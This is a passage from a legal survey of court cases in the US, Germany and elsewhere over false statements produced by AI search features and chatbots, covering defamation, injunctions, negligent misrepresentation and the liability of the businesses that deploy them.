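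The lawsuit covers 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, all after the second letter. Five date from 14 August. The outputs included accusations of rape, stalking and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Four placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot. The last, five days before he sued, described him shooting a man in the leg and pleading guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck also alleges that Google's systems made up sources for their accusations. Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true.

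Delaware's pleading standard explains much of the result. A motion to dismiss tests whether the claimant would have a case if the alleged facts were true. Federal courts ask whether the claim is plausible, while Delaware courts ask only whether success is "reasonably conceivable", which they treat as close to merely possible. They also accept vague allegations that give the defendant notice of the claim, and draw every reasonable inference in the claimant's favour. Google argued that defamation claims must meet a higher standard because of their effect on free speech, but Adams found no Delaware decision that clearly set one. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discussed these "unusually permissive" rules in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

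Google's main objection was that Starbuck had not shown who received the outputs. The company accused him of deliberately misusing its tools to produce them, and told the court that he had failed to name "a single person who was actually misled", according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). Starbuck's lawyer called this victim blaming. The complaint says the recipients included his children and colleagues. It also describes two strangers who approached him in 2025 and referred to Google's AI, one asking about assault allegations and the other believing he had taken part in the riot. At the hearing, his lawyer accepted that the two strangers would eventually have to be identified and questioned.

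Starbuck's complaint includes the allegation that an output from Google's own system put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe this output while describing the system as a persistent source of falsehoods. Adams replied that Google was asking her to assume the system never produced a true statement. She thought it possible that the system tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had given the total without manipulation by Starbuck. From this she could infer that at least some of those users had seen at least some of the 22 statements.

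This inference was enough for the case to proceed, but the number is weak evidence because the model may have fabricated it. Starbuck can now request Google's server logs in discovery, and they should show whether anyone else received these statements.

Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams declined to follow it, mainly because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl saw, knew and did. Starbuck could not be expected to supply comparable evidence before discovery. The allegations also differed, because Walters had relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that its chatbot made mistakes, whereas Starbuck said that he had warned Google about false statements and that Google had intentionally biased its system against him.

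Google also wanted the court to accept that its AI tools carried accuracy warnings, but Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and Google had not attached them as an exhibit. Adams refused to take judicial notice of the warnings, which would have meant accepting their contents as fact without evidence. She did not know how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. She postponed deciding their legal effect until later in the case.

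Adams considered both letters and the earlier posts on X in assessing actual malice. Neither side had given her the letters, so she did not know which statements they covered. She accepted that they might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for Google's outputs, who then did nothing. Since both letters came before the 22 outputs, this could only be true if Google's systems had already been making the same accusations. If the letters were about other statements, Starbuck would have to show that a general warning was enough. Google also argued that its lawyers were not the people responsible for what its AI tools produced. Adams was not ready to exclude them, because building and managing such a system is a team effort.

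Starbuck's most unusual evidence is an output that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, without discovery, that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this use of a chatbot's apparent admission against its maker. When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh had written on The Volokh Conspiracy that the admissions were red herrings, but that ignoring Starbuck's complaints might show actual malice. This seems right, because a model trained to continue a conversation can produce a confession when pressed, and the text is no evidence of what any engineer intended, while a dated letter shows when Google received a warning.

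Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory. Adams analysed the case on that basis and wrote that she took no position on whether such claims are viable. Claims Journal (2026) also reported that she had put off the new legal issues. The decision is therefore a weak precedent for the view that generated text is legally the company's own statement, but it allows Starbuck to demand Google's internal documents.

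### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit against Google is in federal court, where the pleading standard is stricter. Keene is an author who worked for the FBI, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia as the source. A later version added that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

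The series is about how Keene befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison to obtain a confession. Hall is serving a life sentence, and articles about the case often mention both men. The system may have made the error by attributing Hall's sentence to Keene, though no court has established this.

Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of their disclaimers, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). It also described the answers as starting points for research. This argument is difficult for a search company to make, since people use its search engine to find facts and Google places the AI-written answer above the results.

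Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the claim go ahead in September, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) also reported. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, so he could not settle the issue on a motion to dismiss. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene will have to prove actual malice. Keene says one of his original exhibits was dismissed at Google's request, and he has left it out of the new version of his complaint.

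Keene filed that version on 14 October 2026, and it concentrates on what Google did after he complained. He says he contacted the company twice in May 2025 and again after a further statement in late June. Google allegedly apologised in private and blamed an unknown error in its AI platform. Yet in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. He names people who he says saw the same or similar results. If he can prove the apology and the repetition, he will have better evidence than Starbuck's chatbot transcripts, because it will show that someone at Google acknowledged the error before it recurred.

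Some of the newer statements are harder to sue over because Keene did go to prison for drug dealing, as he has described in a memoir. In July an AI Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September others called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin" and said he had received ten years for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons crime and was never a kingpin. A court would have to decide whether the added details make these statements materially false, meaning they damage him significantly more than the truth would.

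### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and that it lost contracts after customers saw the accusation. Google moved the case from state to federal court in 2025, as Mealey's reported in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview*. Wolf River asked the federal judge to send it back, and the case returned to state court in January 2026. By then, no judge had ruled on whether the AI Overview was defamatory.

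This case could test questions that the better-known suits leave open. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will need to prove only negligence, and it can argue that Google's design choices were negligent. For example, before displaying the accusation in its AI Overview, Google could have checked whether any of the pages it had retrieved named Wolf River as a defendant.

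The alleged losses are also unusually concrete. A customer who cancels a contract and explains why can supply evidence of publication, belief and financial harm. Wolf River will still have to show that the AI Overview caused the cancellations, since customers may cancel because of the price or something else they read. But witnesses and business records can show why a customer cancelled much more easily than how millions of anonymous users reacted to a chatbot.

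### Settlement, arbitration and overstated summaries

Before he sued Google, Starbuck had sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser, according to Feiner, in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement is little evidence of the strength of his claim, because it came before any ruling and a company may settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of internal documents. It also gave Starbuck a role in improving the product, which a court would have been unlikely to order.

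In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, with the criminal record of a man who had a very similar name. The case went to arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration is private, depends on an agreement between the parties, and usually produces no published decision. The move to arbitration limits Volokh's argument that terms of use do not bind the person a chatbot defames, because many such people will have accepted the provider's terms as ordinary users.

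Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI outputs that exaggerated the outcome of a real case against him. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused him of raising about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors through an unregistered and fraudulent sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had failed to register the sale, but left the fraud allegations for trial because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid a $100,000 penalty. The AI outputs, however, described a court ruling that he had committed securities fraud. He says Google and X kept producing this claim after he told them it was wrong.

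In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh compares the dispute to ordinary libel cases against newspapers. He thinks a sample answer from Grok, X's chatbot, correctly attributed the fraud allegation to the SEC but was apparently wrong to attribute it to a court as well. The companies can argue that the error added little harm, since the SEC had publicly accused Grybniak of fraud. Grybniak can reply that readers give more weight to a judge's finding than to a regulator's accusation. Both sides can compare the output with a real court record, so neither needs to establish how the model works to show what it got wrong.

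### How the rulings compare

None of these decisions accepted that a chatbot's answer cannot be a publication. Proving who received the answer is harder. Courts can presume that somebody read a newspaper edition that went on sale, and Adams cited a federal appeals decision on that rule when she rejected Google's demand for details of each recipient. The comparison is imperfect because every copy of a newspaper contains the same words, whereas an AI system can give each user a different answer. Starbuck's screenshots may show only the answers Starbuck received. Keene sensibly responded to this problem by naming other people who saw similar results.

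The courts also differ on how much it matters whether the recipient believed the statement. Cason took into account that Riehl had not believed ChatGPT. In Delaware the question is whether a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, and Adams held that Starbuck did not have to show that anyone believed it. Under that approach Riehl's disbelief would not alone have defeated Walters's claim, although OpenAI could still have argued that no reasonable reader would take the answer as fact.

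Disclaimers have therefore helped one company win, after evidence showed exactly what one reader saw, but they have not yet led to an early dismissal in any of the main cases. A company relying on them will need records of each warning's wording, position and date, and proof that the relevant users saw it. Even then, the warnings may have less effect on an ordinary person running a quick search than on a journalist who knows that the tool produces false statements.

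A claimant has a stronger case on fault after complaining to the company, but no court has yet decided what the company must do in response. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this at the pleading stage, but the question will come up again if the case reaches trial. A company may also learn nothing from a complaint about one accusation that would help it assess the next. Keene's messages in 2025 gave Google reason to know that the life sentence was false, but Google did not necessarily learn anything from them about gun dealing. Starbuck's letters will raise the same issue once the court sees them.

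Damages have received the least attention. Walters failed partly because he had suffered no loss. Google argued that Starbuck's claim should be governed by Tennessee law, which does not presume damages. Adams held that Starbuck could proceed under either state's law, since Tennessee allows compensation for emotional distress and he had described his fear of attacks on himself and his family. She did not assess what that fear was worth or how much of it Google had caused. Keene's complaint gives at least $2.5 million on its first page but later asks for what appears to be $250 million, without explaining the difference.

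A claimant who survives a motion to dismiss gains access to the company's logs, complaint records and internal messages, and a stronger position in settlement talks. Surviving the motion does not establish that the statement reached anyone, that the company was at fault or that the claimant suffered harm. Walters also got past that stage but lost sixteen months later, when the judge looked at the evidence. Feiner reported that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot. The 2026 rulings in *Starbuck* and *Keene* allowed claims to continue but awarded no damages.

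## Court decisions in Germany, and the tests used in other countries

While American claimants were still trying to get past motions to dismiss, several people and organisations in Germany obtained court orders against false AI-generated statements. They mostly asked for injunctions, which order a company to stop making a statement, rather than damages. Regional courts (Landgerichte, LG) decided all the cases in the table, and their decisions do not bind other courts.

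| Court and date | System | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, February 2024 | Automated company-data website | A company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets | Operator liable |
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overviews | Wrong medical information about an operation | Refused, because the overview was not false |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok, posting on X | A campaign group received state funding | Injunction |
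| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews | Two publishers ran subscription scams | Injunction on most points |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Perfume trademarks appeared in answers recommending imitations | Refused |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | AI Mode | A doctor had a criminal conviction | Injunction |

### The Munich case

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May to stop repeating accusations that its AI Overviews had generated against two publishing companies. One owns 12 publishing brands and runs an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. The case concerned searches in January 2026 for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

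The first overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It connected the publishers with companies accused of running "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for something that costs money. A second overview, six days later, added that Verlagshaus24 billed people after phone calls that never took place. The publishers had no connection with the other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

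On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to a web form, where they resubmitted the complaint. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Its overviews later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company.

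Google argued that this correction made an injunction unnecessary. The judges disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, and it said it could not rule out the system generating them again. Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German civil law lets the victim of an unlawful interference demand that the party responsible, the *Störer*, stop it. A direct Störer causes the interference itself, and an indirect Störer contributes to what someone else does. Neither has to be at fault (LG München I, 2026, original German text). A search engine that only helps users find other people's pages is an indirect Störer and has limited duties. It becomes directly responsible if a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for the content.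 Google said it was only displaying third parties' information.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* identifies three arguments behind the court's decision. One was that the overviews used their own wording and structure. They confirmed that there was a scam, listed its supposed features and advised readers what to do, and none of the linked pages was organised this way. The judges attributed the overviews to Google because it had chosen to offer the AI system and only Google could influence the algorithms.

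The court put more weight on the absence of some of the claims from any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of frequently switching between those names. This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because anyone can test it by comparing the overview with the pages it cites. The unsupported claims would probably also satisfy the American "material contribution" test, because the false accusation came from Google's system.

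The remaining argument was about the victims. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obviously unlawful statements, nobody would have to remove a false accusation that took some work to disprove. Volokh made a similar point about victims in the United States. The argument is a good reason not to extend the lenient rules for search engines to text that has no other author, although it does not prove that the words were Google's.

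The judgment also covers statements that Google did not invent. Google submitted customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, and argued that the overview was based on them. The judges replied that Google had adopted these claims by composing its own statements from them, in words the reviewers had not used. Google therefore had to show that the claims were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. A company that presents complaints as established facts could be liable even if it summarises them accurately, although wording such as "some customers report" might change the result.

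Google's free speech argument was weaker because a machine had written the text. The court classed the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But an algorithm had produced it and it didn't express anyone's belief, so the judges treated it mainly as part of Google's commercial activity. The opinion also relied on a false connection with other companies, and the court gave more weight to the publishers' interest in their reputation.

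### Why the older search rulings did not help Google

Both sides cited two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 it ruled that a search engine does not have to check pages before listing them. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten their existence. It added that a search company normally has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it cannot easily find out whether they are telling the truth. The company has to act only when someone specifically points out an obvious violation.

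Munich Regional Court I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on without contacting their authors. People could still find information through the ordinary list of links, so the internet did not depend on AI Overviews. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave the court no evidence.

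Comparing an overview with its sources is a useful standard of care because it is specific. It would have revealed the invented connection in this case, but it would not catch every error, since an overview can accurately repeat a false statement from a linked page.

The 2013 decision on autocomplete was closer to the Munich case. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for search suggestions, because its program had created the combinations of words from users' earlier searches. But Google normally had to act only once it knew that a suggestion might be unlawful. The Munich judges distinguished the two cases because autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an AI Overview weighs up the sources and gives an answer. The word "scam" after a company's name may make a user suspicious, but the overview confirmed the suspicion and explained how the alleged fraud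 worked.

The judges also denied Google the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act, because they considered the statements Google's own and not content it stored for others. The exemption might not have prevented an injunction, since the act allows national courts to order a provider to end or prevent an infringement. Losing it probably matters more when someone claims damages.

Google also argued that users could see the links, understood that the overview summarised other websites and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable even if readers could disprove the statement with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages and online teasers that make sense on their own, since many people read no further. The AI Overview also made sense on its own, and its text contained no warning that it might be unreliable.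 The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check all the links. They did not decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the result.

### What the publishers lost, and the position on appeal

The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to prove it was false, and their sworn statement did not address it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this statement, and although readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, the court could not prohibit Google from causing people to form an opinion. Each publisher had to pay 10 per cent of the court costs.

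The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It said one might consider requiring a check only after notice, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. If notice is required, Google will be in a similar position to a distributor, except that it will have to investigate violations that are not obvious. If notice is not required, a claimant could obtain an injunction over the first false answer. The court's classification of Google as a direct Störer favours liability without notice, but the judges evidently saw a case for requiring it.

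Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal decision had appeared by early December, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force. Any appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court and end there, because injunction cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure. The Federal Court could rule only if one side brought full proceedings, so a national precedent may take years.

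### Other German decisions

The Kiel Regional Court rejected automation as an excuse in February 2024. A website used software to collect official notices about companies and publish them automatically. The software attached a notice to the wrong company, and the site reported that this company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator directly responsible because the operator had chosen to publish information with this software. No language model wrote any of the text, so the case did not raise the question of who the author was. It is still relevant to AI systems that attach one person's record to another.

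In August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. It wrote that the campaign group Campact received a high share of its funding from the federal government. Campact objected and denied receiving any federal funding. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the statement on 23 September, without an oral hearing. xAI had been able to respond in writing but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

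The Hamburg judges expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok had described them as fact-based. They did not accept that users discount a post because an AI wrote it. They also held that the company running the account had adopted the post by presenting it there. The order has only two sentences on this point, and nobody argued the other side in detail, so the later Munich judgment is more useful as an explanation of the law. But the reasoning fits a public bot well, because the operator supplies both the account and the words.

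The Aachen case extended the Munich approach to AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask an AI questions and follow-ups. On 28 August 2026, a doctor who had recently left a university hospital learned from a colleague about AI Mode's answers about him. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the answers described him as suspended by his employer, criminally convicted and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this was about a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on 15 September was also unsuccessful, and on 24 September the court prohibited three versions of the text.

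The Aachen judges relied on both Google's responsibility for its AI search and its knowledge of the error after two complaints. They did not have to decide whether liability required notice, so the question from Munich is still open. They also thought that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a doubtful test, because a model's reply may support an objection whether or not the objection is correct. Comparing the original answer with the source pages, as the Munich court suggested, would be more reliable.

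A claim still requires a false statement. In Frankfurt, a doctors' association used competition law, rather than the law on reputation, to challenge an AI Overview about a cosmetic operation. It lost because the overview, read as a whole, was not false. However, heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports the court's view that AI errors can, under certain conditions, unlawfully obstruct competitors. Businesses may therefore have another claim when a dominant search company's answers drive customers away, even if the answers do not accuse them of anything.

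The decision most favourable to Google came from Berlin four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume distributor complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode used its trademarks when they recommended "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands. LG Berlin II (2026) refused an injunction. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees that Google has only created a new format for search results, in which an AI summarises other people's content. It also held that Google does not have to distance itself from the summary and has no decisive influence on what it contains.

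The law firm SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026). It notes that the Berlin answers largely stayed within the content of the search results, while the Munich overviews added accusations and advice. The legal questions also differed. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and Google was not selling perfume.

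This explains the results but not all of the reasoning. The Berlin judges said that users would see the text as a summary of third-party content even if it did not refer expressly to its sources. They also thought that other people's publications determined the content, whereas the Munich judges emphasised Google's control over the algorithms. These views conflict, and a higher court will probably have to choose between them. The Munich view is more convincing for a false accusation that appears on none of the source pages, because no third party could have determined that content. The Berlin view is more plausible for a summary that is faithful to its sources and clearly attributes their claims.

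### England, Australia and Canada

English law never adopted the American fault requirements, so a claimant does not have to prove that a publisher was careless. The main obstacle is the Defamation Act 2013, which requires that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider the statement's actual effect as well as how bad the words are. The Munich publishers, who obtained their injunction without showing any lost sales, would probably have failed this test. A private chatbot answer to one stranger could also fail it, though an answer to a prospective employer might pass.

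English claimants also have to show that the company was a publisher. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google did not publish the extracts in its search results, because users chose the search terms and software produced the extracts without human involvement. Google could make the same argument about AI Overviews. But the extracts contained other people's words, and the judge described Google as a facilitator. That description is harder to apply to a company whose system composes a new accusation.

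The High Court of Australia has taken a broader view of publication. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), it held that newspapers could be publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages without intending to publish the defamatory words. It was enough that they had voluntarily taken part in communicating the comments, by setting up the pages and encouraging readers to post. An AI company that builds a chatbot to answer the public's questions seems to take a more active part than the newspapers did. The Australian approach largely avoids the American problem of finding an employee who knew about the statement, at least on the question of whether the company published it.

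The following year, in *Google v Defteros*, the same court held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. The Supreme Court of Canada had similarly held in *Crookes v Newton* (2011) that a hyperlink alone does not publish the page it leads to. The person who creates the link is liable only if they repeat the defamatory content. These rulings protect the source links in an AI answer but not necessarily the answer itself, because a reader can learn from a summary that a builder went to prison without clicking on any link.

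Most Australian states and territories have also required claimants to show serious harm since 2021. Canada has no such general requirement, and its courts presume falsity and damage once the claimant shows that the defendant published defamatory words about them. Ontario judges can dismiss some claims over matters of public interest at an early stage if the harm is not serious enough to outweigh the value of the speech.

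Publishers in Canada have a defence of responsible communication if they took reasonable steps to verify a story of public interest. An AI company would find it difficult to use this defence for an answer that no person had checked, but it might point to automatic checks against reliable sources. The defence could then give companies a reason to build such checks.

These countries have far fewer AI disputes than the United States. The Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but did not take the case to court. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac said in December 2025 that organisers had cancelled his concert after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender. The lost booking would help him prove harm in any of the three countries.

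### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or, in some circumstances, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

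These rules would help someone facing an AI company that withholds its test results, but they do not cover damage to reputation. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. Its recitals (the explanatory introduction) rule out claims based only on purely economic loss or a breach of privacy. A company like Verlagshaus24 could not use the directive, and neither could a person whose only harm from a false accusation was losing a job.

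Someone who became clinically depressed after a chatbot falsely accused them of a crime might have an argument. They would still have to show that the software was defective, and the recitals state that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle under the previous directive. A reader was injured after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could argue that a model that invents convictions is different because the fault lies in how the software works, but a manufacturer would cite *Krone* in reply.

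The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims for damages against AI companies, but withdrew it in 2025. Compensation for a damaged reputation therefore still depends mainly on national law, although individuals can also complain under data-protection law.

### Why an injunction asks less of a claimant

The Munich publishers submitted emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of the results page, and these proved that Google had displayed the overviews. They did not have to find a customer who believed the accusation, identify a responsible engineer or calculate a loss. For most of the factual accusations, Google had to show that the statements were true. In an American damages suit over a matter of public concern, the claimant normally has to prove both falsity and fault.

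German injunction proceedings are also fast. The Munich court ruled about four months after the first search, and the doctor in Aachen got his order in less than four weeks. In Delaware, Robby Starbuck needed nine months to get past Google's motion to dismiss. English courts usually refuse an injunction before trial if the defendant intends to prove that the statement is true, under the rule in *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891).

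The lower requirements make sense because an injunction also imposes less on the defendant. Google has to stop making particular false statements, which it had no legitimate interest in making, but does not have to pay for the harm already caused. A claimant who wants damages in Germany generally has to prove intent or negligence, so the difficult questions about system design and reasonable care would return. Fault also matters if the statement reappears, because a court can impose a fine, payable to the state, only if the company culpably violated the order.

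An early injunction carries a financial risk for the claimant as well. If a court later finds that the injunction was unjustified from the start, the claimant must compensate the defendant for the losses it caused, even if the claimant acted in good faith.

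## Businesses that use someone else's model: chatbot promises, contracts and insurance

Google builds the models behind its AI Overviews, so the German judges did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. A shop, airline or clinic with a customer-service bot usually licenses the model from a developer and may pay a contractor to set it up. If the bot gives a false answer, the business can try to blame the software, the developer or the contractor.

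### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline's rule was that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for a refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

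Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the business owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between an airline and its customer created a duty of care.

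Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarised this, in his own words rather than the airline's, as in effect a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

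He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what he thought Moffatt had paid and the cost of two bereavement fares with taxes. The two tickets actually add up to C$10 more than the figure he used. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Although the claim was not for breach of contract, the award meant Moffatt paid roughly the price the chatbot had led them to expect.

The Moffatt decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a private-law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, but according to The Decoder, the airline was probably still using a scripted one in 2022. If so, somebody had written or approved the false sentence, which makes carelessness easy to establish. With a language model, a claimant may have to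 show what a careful business would have done, such as testing the bot on common refund questions.

### How the claim differs from defamation

The victim of negligent misrepresentation is the person who received the statement and acted on it, not the person it was about. Unlike a defamation claimant, Moffatt did not have to show that anyone else saw the answer, but did have to prove a financial loss. A customer who notices the error before paying usually has no claim. Both defamation and negligent misrepresentation claims are made against the deployer because it chose to give the public these answers under its own name, whereas the developer had no dealings with the customer.

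Disclaimers may be a better defence against claims by misled customers than against claims by defamed strangers. Volokh objected that the defamed person never agreed to the chatbot's terms, but a customer may well have. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms and failed because it did not give the tribunal a copy. Consumer law may still limit what liability such terms can exclude.

Customers can also argue that the bot made a binding deal. Under the rule of apparent authority, a business is bound by an agent's promise if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose bot generated a coupon code for 80 per cent off. The system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who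 has seen the system reject a code will struggle to show that they reasonably believed the discount was real. The Decoder suggests that a court might enforce even a one-dollar car price that a user got from a dealership's bot. This seems unlikely, since courts generally do not let buyers take advantage of an offer they know is a mistake. Moffatt had less reason to doubt the answer he received, because it described an ordinary refund procedure.

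### Decisions since Moffatt

The most detailed ruling on a business's chatbot comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment, sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 its chatbot confirmed to a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

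Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the bot and trained it only on the company's website texts and FAQs, which contained no such error. It also argued that the bot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court rejected this defence on 12 May 2026. The judges compared the bot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated such software as its operator's own commercial activity. The judges added that Aesthetify was responsible for its contractor's work.

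The judges also relied on what Aesthetify did after the association complained. It switched the bot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges considered these changes proof that the company controlled what its bot told customers. A repair made after a complaint does not by itself show that the company should have foreseen the problem. But the court also explained that this question was predictable because patients considering cosmetic procedures want to know a doctor's qualifications, and Aesthetify advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a bot that unexpectedly accused a stranger of a crime.

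Aesthetify argued that its chatbot's answers could not influence customers because everyone knows that AI makes mistakes. The judges found no evidence of such general distrust. They thought that many people trust computers more than humans, and that Aesthetify would not have installed the bot if its customers distrusted it. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

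The court prohibited the statements and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 towards the association's costs. No patient had to prove a loss, because German law lets consumer associations sue over misleading commercial practices. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

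DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that Hamm and *Moffatt* may be part of a trend towards making companies, in effect, strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. This goes further than the decisions themselves. Rivers found Air Canada negligent, and the Hamm court was considering an injunction, for which German law does not require fault.

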